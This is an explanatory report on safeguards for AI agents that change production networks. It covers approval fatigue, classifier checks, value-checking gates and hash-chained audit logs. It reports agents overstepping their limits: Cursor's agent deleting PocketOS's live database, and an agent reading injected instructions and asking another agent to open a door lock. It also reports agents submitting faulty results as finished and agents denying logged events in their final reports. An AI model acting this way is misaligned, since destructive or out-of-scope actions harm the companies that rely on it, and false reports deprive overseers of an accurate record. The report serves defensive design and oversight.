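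Some agents have limits that stop them automatically. Marvis stops restarting a stuck port after three tries and reports the problem. Claude Code returns to manual approval when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session, and ends the run if no user is available. Similar limits would help if netops-agent lost contact with edge-1 and kept trying other ways to reach it.

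### How well people catch harmful actions

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of requests if only 1 in 100 were harmful.

Planting a harmful request is a better test of human approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6 percent.

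Anthropic sells the product that did well in this test. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so an engineer responsible for edge-1 might read more carefully. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because a network engineer who approves commands all day would face the same repetition.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because Anthropic did not assign the modes at random, and people may have kept manual approval for their riskier jobs.

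Reviewers approve far fewer harmful requests when they see more than the next action. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Volunteers with an ordinary prompt, which described only the next action, approved 55.0 percent of the harmful requests. Those who also saw the user's original restrictions and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5 percent. Another group saw the same facts as a statement of what the action would do, linked to the evidence, and approved 24.2 percent. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance.

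These better decisions took longer, with a median of 33 seconds with the statement and 16 with the ordinary prompt. People who saw the statement also refused more harmless requests, 14.2 percent compared with 8.3 percent. On edge-1, a verifier could supply such a statement, so the reviewer would read "this will block SSH from the management network" instead of "commit".

People may approve an action that exceeds the agent's task even after a correct warning. In a study by Yan, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6 percent of those seven. In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants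 in this group still approved 46.1 percent of the seven. Some of the seven were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed.

Another group in Yan's study wrote standing rules beforehand and blocked the least. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they chose "ask" in 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked about actions beyond the task, they approved two-thirds of them. Neither Yan nor Hossain and colleagues tested network engineers on router changes, so the exact rates may not apply to Alice's team.

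### How well automatic checks do

Classifiers that approve actions automatically also make mistakes. In Anthropic's early tests, its classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded what the user had authorized, and blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

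Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's equivalent caught 90.3 percent of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. In their snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what an agent can damage. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7, and only 3 of those refusals led the agent to stop and ask the user. This arrangement saves people a great deal of work, but much of the saving comes from the sandbox, and every commit on edge-1 would be outside it.

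Automatic checks do much worse when the request is vague. Ji and colleagues found in April 2026 that Claude Code let through 81.0 percent of actions that exceeded the scope of deliberately ambiguous requests. In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same tasks. Their automatic checks approved between 54 and 93 percent of out-of-scope actions, and stronger models did not reliably do better.

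Most of these errors occurred because the products lacked the relevant rules. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in earlier tool output, such as a rule that the user could delete only her own files. Yang and colleagues then added a statement of the permitted environment, owner and component to each request. When tested again on the same recorded actions, the three products approved between 8 and 26 percent of the out-of-scope actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones.

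Some errors remained even with clear rules. In one run, Codex rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. A company that wants its limits enforced therefore has to treat lack of authority as enough reason to refuse an action, however small the risk appears.

### An illustration with 500 requests a week

Suppose a network team's agents make 500 requests a week and 1 percent of them, or five, are harmful. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of the harmful requests stops three. The other two reach the network each week, or about 104 a year. If the reviewer approves every harmless request, the overall approval rate is 99.4 percent. A manager would struggle to distinguish this from the 100 percent rate of a reviewer who approves everything without reading it.

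The table applies measured error rates to the same 500 requests. The rates come from different tasks, so they can't rank the methods.

| Who or what checks | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer in the illustration | 2.0 | 0 (assumed) |
| Volunteers with an ordinary prompt, Hossain and colleagues | 2.8 | 41 |
| Volunteers who saw the consequence, Hossain and colleagues | 1.2 | 70 |
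| Claude Code's check with the scope unstated, Yang and colleagues | 3.3 | 208 |
| The same check with the scope stated, Yang and colleagues | 0.4 | 10 |

Sending fewer requests to the reviewer helps only if the gate still refers most of the harmful ones. Suppose it refers 50 of the 500, including four of the five harmful ones, and the fifth runs automatically. The reviewer must then catch more than 75 percent of those four to beat the original 60 percent, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. She may manage this, because she can spend ten times as long on each request. But if the gate refers only two of the five, even a perfect reviewer catches fewer harmful requests than before.

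### Which changes should have a reviewer

Companies that sell unattended modes still recommend human review for some work. Anthropic advises users to check "high-stakes changes to production infrastructure" themselves. Microsoft's *Run Modes* recommends approval for production incidents and security alerts, although it lists autonomous operation as the default for incident response plans. Amazon also has a peer-review rule for production access.

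People who want mandatory review point out that a colleague may know things nobody has written down. She may remember the infected machine at the partner firm, or know that a customer is moving its systems through edge-2 that night. The results from Yang and colleagues support this, since most of the actions that went wrong broke unwritten rules. An engineer who reviews two scheduled changes a day, for ten minutes each, is also unlikely to suffer the fatigue that Anthropic measured after 50 prompts.

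Mandatory review makes sense for changes that are hard to undo, affect many services or could remove the company's means of recovery, such as changes to core routing, the AAA server, logging and any access list that carries management traffic. It also makes sense for any type of change the agent hasn't made before. It is less suitable for fixing a stuck port or a loop, because the delay may do more harm than a wrong fix. Requiring review for every change to "production" would be too broad, since nearly every change a network agent makes is to a live network.

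Microsoft suggests requiring approval of changes for the first two to four weeks, then automating whatever the team always approves. This treats approval as evidence that a change is safe, but it isn't if the approver clicked by habit. The trial may also be too short. If 1 percent of changes of a certain type were harmful, a team that saw 20 of them in a month would have an 82 percent chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing no harmful ones. The company would learn more by checking what earlier changes did to the network, including those made by hand.

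### Approving the plan once

A company can avoid most prompts by having a person approve the whole plan before the agent starts. NIST mentions such "flight plans" as a way to reduce consent fatigue. For CHG-4127, Alice's colleague would read a short plan: add the rule on edge-1 below the line that blocks 203.0.113.77, test management access and the partner's connection, confirm the commit, then repeat on edge-2. If a test fails, the agent stops.

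If the colleague had to approve each command, the agent would interrupt her many times during the same job, often for something as harmless as reading a list. She would see one step at a time and could easily miss that a test was absent or that the agent had both routers open at once. A plan shows her the steps together, which makes such problems easier to see. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely, though a developer may reject a plan because she prefers another approach rather than because it is dangerous.

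Stating a clear scope at the start also seems to improve agents' work. Yang and colleagues reran 128 operations tasks on each of the three products with the permitted scope included in the request. No agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25 to 94 percent for Claude Code and from 34 to 99 percent for Codex. But the scope statements were complete and correct because they came from the benchmark's answer key. A plan that Alice writes in a hurry may be incomplete or wrong. The tests also didn't include anyone trying to mislead the agent.

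The plan also has to be enforced, because the agent still composes its commands as it goes. The harness or broker can compare each commit with the approved plan and stop if they differ. A very strict comparison makes the agent ask for approval again whenever edge-2 uses a different name for its access list, while a loose one lets the agent reinterpret the plan. For CHG-4127, the plan could reasonably specify the two routers, the rule, its position and the tests, and leave the agent free to read configurations and find the names it needs.

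## Whether limits on access contain an agent's mistakes

An approved plan, a narrow token and a pipeline all depend on some limit that the agent can't cross. The more often agents get network changes wrong, the more these limits have to contain.

### How often agents get network changes wrong

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on small emulated networks that ran manufacturers' own router software. Each agent received a description of the network and a set of goals. It had up to 20 turns, in which it could read configurations, apply commands, run diagnostic commands and wait for the routers to settle. Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved, for example which path a router had chosen. The 480 tasks came from 96 templates, each with five versions that differed in details such as addresses and interfaces. Four models attempted every task with and without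 a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it acts, for a total of 3,840 runs.

| Model | Thinking | Average share of tests passed | Tasks passed in full | Faulty result submitted as finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | off | 33.7% | 4.6% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 45.7% | 9.4% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 65.6% | 23.3% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 72.8% | 42.1% | 40.0% |
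| DeepSeek V4 Flash | off | 91.4% | 65.6% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | on | 93.3% | 79.4% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 96.1% | 85.2% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | on | 86.2% | 73.8% | 9.8% |

The best setup failed about 15 percent of the tasks. In 3.3 percent of its runs the agent submitted a faulty network as finished, and in the other failures it ran out of turns. Running out of turns is not much safer on a live network, because the commands already applied stay in effect unless something undoes them. Thinking helped the weaker models but hurt DeepSeek V4 Pro, which sometimes sent several actions at once, received an error and stopped without configuring anything.

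By December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 were ahead of all these models. The best current agents probably fail less often, but companies don't always use the best model. Qwen3-8B, which passed fewer than one task in ten, is small enough to run on a company's own machines, which may appeal to a network team that doesn't want to send its configurations elsewhere.

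The scores also leave out most collateral damage, meaning harm to services the change was not meant to affect. The benchmark tests for an unwanted effect only where the task explicitly rules it out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass every test and still break connections outside its task.

Some failures came from missing knowledge, as when an agent used a workaround from one routing protocol in another that has its own command for the job. In other runs the agent kept checking the network without acting on the results, or gave up after one unexpected error. The remaining pattern matters most for access limits. Liu and colleagues call it specification deviation, meaning that the agent changed values the task had fixed. In one run it replaced the given addresses, which began with 192.168, with its own, which began with 10. The configuration was reasonable in itself but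 didn't fit the network. Any permission that let the agent configure those routers would also have let it make this mistake.

Even a run that passed every test included a mistake much like netops-agent's. One goal was to steer traffic for one network over a particular link, and another was to stop a router called Eason from reaching a different network. The agent put a rule for each goal on the same interface of a router called Core, where the later rule replaced the earlier one without an error. The later rule was also in the wrong place, so it cut off a router called Aria instead of Eason. The agent found both problems when it checked the routes, and fixed them. In a real company, people connected through Aria would have lost service in the meantime, but the run got full marks because the tests check only the final state.

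An agent's success on one run is weak evidence that it will succeed on the next. In the median setup, differences between versions of the same template accounted for more than half of the variation in scores, although some of that may be chance variation in the models' output. An agent that succeeds on edge-1 could therefore fail on edge-2, where the addresses are different.

In April 2026, Twabi, Ding and Kondo reported in *NetAgentBench* that agents built on four models, then considered state of the art, solved basic configuration tasks but broke down on expert ones. Some repeated commands that had no effect. Others destroyed parts of the configuration that were already correct, which the paper calls coherence collapse. The tested models are older than the leading models of December, so these results are better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they fail now.

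NetAgentBench also checks whether the agent's commands can safely run twice. One example uses OSPF, a protocol through which neighbouring routers exchange routes. One command stops OSPF on every interface, and the next restarts it on the interface that needs it. This works on a new router, but on one already in service, the first command can briefly break the link with a neighbour before the second restores it. An agent that repeats its work after an error could cause such an interruption with commands that were harmless the first time.

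### The PocketOS deletion

In a real company, the harm from such a mistake depends heavily on what the agent's credential allows. On 24 April 2026 an agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies to manage reservations and payments. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab replied for the hosting company, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

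The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system that developers use for testing. It found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume through Railway's API. The volume held the live database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

Accounts differ on how the agent got the credential it needed. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* quotes Railway's chief executive as saying that a customer's AI had been "granted a fully permission API token". In the two companies' longer statements, Crane and Abdelwahab both write that the agent found the token. Crane writes that it was in a file unrelated to the agent's task, and that he had created it to add and remove custom web domains. Abdelwahab writes that it was a long-lived token on the user's machine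 and covered the whole account. Together, these details suggest that PocketOS made a token for domain work, left it on disk and didn't know that it could also delete databases.

Crane and Abdelwahab still disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a safer token. Crane complains that Railway tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says Railway offers tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, and that project tokens can be limited to one environment. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Project tokens address Crane's complaint about environments, but none of the three types restricts which operations a token can perform within its reach. Only Railway's OAuth option, which it designed for other companies' apps, offers finer permissions.

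A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But Crane needed a token for his services' domains, and if those services were live, the token had to work in the live environment. By Abdelwahab's description, even Railway's narrowest ordinary token for that environment might have let the agent delete the volume.

Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but its API lacked this safeguard and carried them out at once. Crane believed the backups had gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway turned out to have other backups at a separate site. Tom's Hardware reports that PocketOS got its data back, and Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its API. The delay protects customers whatever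 a token's scope, and it would also have helped if Crane had run the same command himself by mistake.

Written instructions failed as a safeguard. Crane says that Cursor's built-in rules and his own project rules both prohibited destructive commands, and he concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". He also quotes a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Models compose such explanations afterwards, when asked, so the confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The agent was working on a staging task and deleted a live volume, which is better evidence that it had the wrong target.

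### A destroyed network at DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev lost the live system of DataTalks.Club, the online course provider he founded, while Claude Code was updating a website. Nolan reported in March 2026 that the job involved Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to text files. Terraform keeps a record of the real resources it manages and uses that record to decide what to create, change or remove. After a setup mistake on Grigorev's laptop, the automation destroyed the live network, the services running on it and the database. AWS support later helped him recover the database's contents.

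The AWS credential behind Terraform must have covered all three, since AWS carried out the deletions. This is a harder case for access limits than PocketOS, because deleting infrastructure is part of Terraform's normal work. Grigorev could have used a credential that reached only the website, but a job that changes a network often needs permission to remove parts of it. The missing safeguard was the set of checks he had removed. A lock that someone must release in a separate step would probably have saved the database, as long as the agent couldn't release the lock.

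A narrower role might have prevented the damage here, as in the Kiro case, but to define one, the engineer has to know before the job starts which resources the agent will never need to delete.

### Cloudflare's outage, without an agent

Software can misuse valid authority without any AI model involved. Cloudflare carries traffic for websites and company networks. Some customers bring their own address ranges, called prefixes, which Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet. If Cloudflare withdraws the announcement, other networks can't find the customer. On 20 February 2026, it mistakenly withdrew about 1,100 prefixes, roughly a quarter of those that customers had brought.

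Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, trace the mistake to a new cleanup task. Customers regularly ask Cloudflare to remove prefixes, and the task was meant to automate this work, which engineers had done by hand. To list the prefixes awaiting deletion, it sent a request with the parameter `pending_delete` but no value. The server applied the filter only when the parameter had a value, so it returned every customer's prefix. The task treated all of them as due for deletion and began removing them.

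The task started at 17:56 UTC and an engineer stopped it at 18:46. Some customers restored their own service through the dashboard, but about 300 prefixes had also lost other settings, which Cloudflare's engineers had to repair. Tuber and Trumic say the incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, but in their timeline the impact lasts from 17:56 to 23:03, an hour less.

The cleanup task had permission to delete prefixes because deleting them was its job, so a correct access rule would still have allowed the outage. Taking the permission away would have meant going back to manual deletion, which Cloudflare considered risky and was trying to replace.

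The case weakens the argument that agents create an entirely new kind of danger. A conventional program, like PocketOS's agent, sent a valid request that deleted far more than anyone wanted. But the faulty line had been in Cloudflare's code for two weeks before it went live, and a reviewer could have found it. Reviewers and testers missed it because they concentrated on what happened when a customer made a request, not when a task ran by itself. An agent composes its request during the job, so nobody can review it in advance, and the check has to be where the request arrives.

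Cloudflare's planned repairs would also work for an agent. It plans to define the parameter more strictly, so that software can recognise a malformed request. It also plans a circuit breaker that would halt changes when too many prefixes disappear or when they disappear too quickly. CHG-4127 calls for one new line on each of two routers, so a company could stop netops-agent automatically if it tried to change three routers or remove any line. Separation within the network can also contain a mistake, as it did in Bracciale and colleagues' tests, which kept each customer's routes in a separate table.

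### How an agent does harm with valid authority

An agent can take a suitable action on the wrong target. Deleting an unused volume in staging might have been a reasonable repair, but the volume at PocketOS was in use in production. An access limit prevents this mistake only if it allows access to the right target and blocks access to the wrong one. Separate credentials for staging and production do this. But if edge-2 has one access list for partners and another with a similar name for customers, a token for edge-2 probably covers both.

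An agent may also find a stray credential during its work, and the limits on its own token don't apply to that second one. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which gives agents short-lived tokens for chosen projects and leaves no tokens on disk. He adds that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue", but this can be true only of requests that go through that server. If the agent can also run shell commands and finds an old token in a configuration file, it can call the API directly, as Cursor's agent did. As with Alice's SSH key, the company has to keep such tokens out of the agent's reach.

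In the third case, somebody else directs the agent's authority. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when a party without its legitimate authority gets the program to use that authority on their behalf. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) applies this idea, which dates from the 1980s, to agents that read untrusted text while they hold tools for payments or infrastructure. A stranger who can comment on a ticket can't log in to edge-1, but netops-agent can. If the agent takes the comment for an instruction, edge-1 receives a properly authenticated request from an account that is allowed to make it, so the router accepts the request.

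A harmful instruction can pass from one agent to another. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) set up a household with a web search agent that had no access to the door lock and another agent that controlled it. When hidden instructions told the search agent to ask the other agent to open the door, the other agent opened it. A network team might have one agent that reads tickets and another that configures routers, and denying the first agent access to the routers would not be enough to protect them.

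Misleading log data can cause an agent to harm the system it administers. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes research in which crafted web requests put misleading entries into a system's monitoring data. Agents that read this data to diagnose faults then took actions that compromised their own systems. Cleaning the data before the agents read it blocked the attacks in those tests.

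Controlling which tools an agent calls, and in what order, doesn't solve the problem either. Ji, Wu and colleagues tested CaMeL, a system in which one model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone, and a separate model without tools reads any untrusted text. A homeowner asked it to read a message and give door access to her daughter, whose ID was in the message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message. CaMeL called the right tools in the right order but gave access to the attacker. The same could happen if Alice asked netops-agent to open edge-1 to the address range in the partner's email and someone had tampered with the email.

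### What permissions leave unchecked

Supporters of narrow scopes argue that an agent can't damage what its credential doesn't give it access to. PocketOS is good evidence for this, since a token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. Within the scope, though, permissions usually specify an action and a resource but don't restrict the values in the command. In the line that Alice wanted to add, `203.0.113.0 0.0.0.255` admits 256 addresses. If the agent writes `203.0.113.0 0.0.255.255` instead, the line admits 65,536. A permission to add lines to that list covers both versions, because the router, the list and the command are the same.

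Mellafe Zuvic examined whether common software for building agents checks such values. The audit covered LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents use Stripe's payment services. All three let a developer decide which tools an agent has, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating. By default, none of them checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses calls that don't comply.

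LangChain looks up the tool named in the model's output and runs it with the values the model supplied. It may check the form of those values, for example that an amount is a number, but not whether the agent is allowed to pay that amount to that account. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of allowed actions and can use a key with restricted permissions, but within those limits it passes on the amount, the customer and other details as the model wrote them.

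The finding is about defaults in published code. A developer can add a check, or require a person's approval, in any of the three products. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine the software on Stripe's own servers, which may apply further checks, and does not describe the defaults as security flaws. The audit also did not cover network tools. But if a team builds netops-agent with one of these products and adds no checks, nothing will check the values the agent supplies unless the broker or the router does.

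How much this matters depends partly on the model. In a related set of simulated attacks, 15 leading models attempted the unauthorized action in 18.9 percent of trials on average, and 12 cheaper models in 60.3 percent. Individual models varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted the action, while some other leading models often did. All the attacks came from one author's collection, so the results are weak evidence of how often a real attacker would succeed. They do suggest that a company that moves routine work to a cheaper model should not assume it will resist attacks as well.

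Mellafe Zuvic's proposed remedy, ScopeGate, is a conventional program that sits between the model and its tools. For each call it checks that:

1. the tool is on a list;
2. restricted values, such as account numbers, are on lists of their own;
3. any amount of money is a real number between zero and a ceiling;
4. the call has a unique key where one is required, so that a repeat doesn't count as new.

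ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error. In a demonstration, LangChain changed a payout account to one an attacker had chosen, and ScopeGate refused the identical call. It also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorized attempts by a model that saw the reason for each refusal. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main test, but that is a very small sample. A program that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still have about a 6 percent chance of allowing ten in a row (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056).

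An early version of ScopeGate had a flaw similar to Cloudflare's. It refused only payments above the ceiling, so it accepted one whose amount was "NaN" ("not a number"), which doesn't count as greater than any number. Cloudflare's server returned everything when it received an empty value. A check on values therefore has to refuse any value it can't interpret.

The permitted values, like a token's scope, must come from a source that the model can't influence. This is fairly easy for payments, because a company knows its own bank accounts. For network changes, the right values differ with every ticket, so the approved ticket has to hold them in fixed fields rather than in prose.

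Network equipment is better suited to this than most software. A TACACS+ server that authorizes each command already receives every argument, so it could reject a line with the wrong mask. It would need a rule for each ticket, but companies mostly write TACACS+ rules for roles, which change far less often than tickets. The comparison below shows what each kind of check would catch in CHG-4127.

| Mistake on edge-1 | Permission to edit access lists on edge-1 | Check of values against the ticket |
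|---|---|---|
| The line admits 65,536 addresses instead of 256 | Allows it | Refuses it |
| The line gives access to a different server | Allows it | Refuses it |
| The line is correct but goes into the customers' list | Allows it | Refuses it only if the ticket names the list |
| The edit replaces the list with the correct line | Allows it | Refuses it only if the check covers the operation too |
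| The ticket itself has the wrong range | Allows it | Allows it |

Checking each call on its own can also miss repetition. Shah and Kathrotia describe how an agent that retries a job, or resumes after a crash, can repeat an approved action several times, each time with a fresh single-use token. Adding the same line twice does little harm, but if the approved change is to remove the top line of a list, each repeat removes a different line. The system that issues the tokens can prevent such repeats by keeping a lasting count of how often each approval has been used.

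### Mandatory access control

A company can also base its limits on where an agent's information came from. Ji, Wu and colleagues built SEAgent to do this using mandatory access control, in which a central policy sets what a program may do and the program can't change that policy. SEAgent labels each tool by whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output can be trusted. It also records what information has reached the agent and from where, and checks this record against its policies before each tool call. One policy blocks moderately or highly sensitive changes after the agent has read unchecked material from outside.

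SEAgent directly addresses the confused deputy problem because it doesn't have to recognise malicious text. It only has to detect that text from an untrusted source came before a sensitive action. On AgentDojo, a common benchmark for such attacks, an agent carried out the attacker's goal in 39.1 percent of cases without SEAgent and in none with it. In the door lock example, SEAgent traced the request from the search agent to the lock agent and blocked it.

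The protection somewhat impairs ordinary work. With SEAgent's memory component switched on, correctness across all tasks in one benchmark fell only from 73.0 to 68.3 percent, but on tasks that needed two tools it fell from 74.4 to 50.0 percent. SEAgent also wrongly blocked two legitimate tasks because the agent had read Wikipedia first. Ji, Wu and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. That would remove the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia.

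Netops-agent's tickets would pose the same dilemma, because it has to read CHG-4127 before it can change edge-1. If the company labels the ticketing system as outside, unchecked material, the policy blocks the change that Alice asked for. If it labels the system as trusted, the policy lets a planted comment through. The company could separate the approved fields of a ticket from its comments and trust only the fields. A check on values needs the same separation. SEAgent can ask the user instead of blocking, but then people may again approve requests without reading them. SEAgent also lets the user permit a pattern permanently.

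The SEAgent paper defines privilege escalation as any action or value beyond what the user's request requires. This would cover netops-agent's replacement of the access list. But the paper assumes that agents exceed their task only when an adversary prompts them to, so its tests leave out honest mistakes. Its own policies mostly avoid checking values, although the policy language can check them. SEAgent also allows calls that no rule covers, which ScopeGate refuses. SEAgent's published policies would therefore probably have allowed the deletion at PocketOS, because the agent was doing an ordinary task, found the token on the company's own machine and, as far as either company has reported, had read nothing from an attacker.

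## What the audit trail must record, and what it can prove

When a limit fails to stop a bad change, the company has to work out from its records what happened. After an outage on edge-1, an investigator who wasn't there would ask seven questions.

| Question | Where the answer should be | What that record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the change? | Change ticket | Whether anyone carried it out |
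| Which agent and model version acted? | Harness log | Whether it had permission |
| What had the model read? | Harness log | Whether that text affected the result |
| Under what authority did it act? | Authorization server's token log | What the agent did with the token |
| Who approved the change? | Approval system | Whether the approved change is the one that ran |
| What ran? | Broker's log and the router's accounting | Who wanted it, and why |
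| What did the network then do? | Post-change checks | What caused the result |

No log in the table records enough to answer more than two of these questions, and many agent logs record too little to answer even two. Shah and Kathrotia describe research that replayed existing records of agents' work through a monitoring program. The records rarely included approvals and never included times, so the monitor could often only flag risky types of action. It caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs.

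The records also need named fields, because plain text is hard to search. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight for each action: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, the human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the material the agent had used, the software versions, and any delegation from another agent. The researchers planted failures in simulated logs and searched for the policy check that mattered. A text search returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a lookup by field returned only that entry.

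### The joined record for CHG-4127

The logs can stay in separate systems if every entry about the same job carries the same identifier. The ticket number alone isn't enough, because the agent may try a job twice. For example, the ticketing system could add a run number and issue CHG-4127/1 when the job starts. The authorization server would put this identifier in the token, the harness would add it to every log entry, and the broker and the checking program would copy it into theirs.

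Edge-1 has no standard accounting field for identifying the run. The broker can work around this by opening a new session on the router for each run and recording the session's line and start time. Edge-1 records both too, so the two records can be matched if the machines' clocks agree fairly closely.

The identifier must come from the harness, never from text that the model reads or writes. In the replay research that Shah and Kathrotia describe, a single planted line defeated a simple check on where information came from in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged.

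The joined record below shows the failure case, in which the broker compares only the new rule with the ticket and misses the "replace". Ben is the colleague who approves the change, and edge-1 sends accounting records for NETCONF commits as well as typed commands.

| Time (UTC) | Source | Entry for CHG-4127/1 |
|---|---|---|
| 08:31:05 | Ticket | Alice asks for one added line on edge-1 and edge-2 |
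| 08:48:40 | Approval system | Ben approves the ticket |
| 08:55:00 | Token log | Token for alice, used by netops-agent, to add access-list entries until 09:25 |
| 08:57:31 | Harness log | The agent reads the ticket and the current access list. Model version and hashes of both texts |
| 08:59:48 | Harness log | The model proposes an edit with one rule and the operation "replace" |
| 08:59:59 | Broker log | The rule matches the ticket. Session opened on edge-1, line vty3 |
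| 09:00:00 | Edge-1 accounting | netops-broker on vty3 commits with a ten-minute timer |
| 09:00:20 | Post-change check | The partner reaches the server. SSH from the management network fails |
| 09:10:20 | Post-change check | SSH works again, and edge-1 has its old list |

Each log alone would mislead the investigator. The ticket describes a correct change with a proper approval. The token is valid and narrowly scoped. The accounting record shows a commit by the broker's account but doesn't mention Alice, the agent or the contents of the new list.

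Together, the entries place the mistake between 08:57:31 and 08:59:48. Alice asked to add a line and Ben approved the addition, but the model's edit replaced the list. The broker accepted the edit because it checked the rule but not the operation. If the ticket's stored text contains no instruction to replace anything, the investigator can also rule out a planted comment in the ticket. The company should repair the broker and has no reason to retrain Alice.

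If the harness log had contained a correct edit but the router had received a "replace", the fault would have been in the broker. If edge-1 had recorded a session that matched no run, it would mean somebody had reached the router another way.

Establishing what the model had read is harder than it looks because a harness doesn't keep everything in the model's context. When the text grows too long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which such summaries kept an average of only 17 percent of the user's constraints. If Alice had told the agent to put the rule below the line that blocks 203.0.113.77, a summary could have dropped that instruction before the model wrote the edit. The harness therefore has to record each summary, along with the constraints in the original text and those that remained in the summary.

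Shah and Kathrotia tested how much these extra entries help. They ran 240 simulated jobs and planted faults in half of them, including lost constraints, reused approvals and false claims about where text had come from. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7 percent of the faults. Their full record revealed 98.3 percent and identified the step responsible in the same share of faulty runs, with no false alarms. Without the fields that link each text to its source, it identified the right step in only 48.3 percent. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the record and the faults, so a real company should expect a lower figure. The tool-call log's low score matters more, since many teams would build that log first.

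### Whether anyone has altered the log

The harness has to send each log entry to another machine as it writes it, so that the agent can't reach the log. That machine should accept new entries but refuse changes to old ones. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) illustrates the need for a separate record, because independent file-system logs kept evidence of events that some agents denied in their final reports.

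People can alter logs too. The team that runs netops-agent might prefer the record to show that the agent had proposed "merge". A hash chain makes this kind of editing visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different value. In a chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the one before:

```
h1 = H(entry 1)
h2 = H(entry 2, h1)
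h3 = H(entry 3, h2)
```

Here are three entries from CHG-4127/1, with invented four-character hashes. The common function SHA-256 produces 64 characters.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:59:48, model proposes "replace" on edge-1 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 08:59:59, broker accepts the edit | 7c1e | b90a |
| 3 | 09:00:20, SSH test fails | b90a | 42d7 |

Suppose someone changes "replace" to "merge" in entry 1. The entry's hash becomes 15f3, which doesn't match the 7c1e stored in entry 2. The forger can update entry 2 to match, but this changes its hash to e268, so entry 3 no longer matches. Once the forger has also updated entry 3, the chain is consistent again, but it ends in 9d06 instead of 42d7. An auditor can detect the forgery only with a copy of 42d7 from somewhere the forger couldn't reach.

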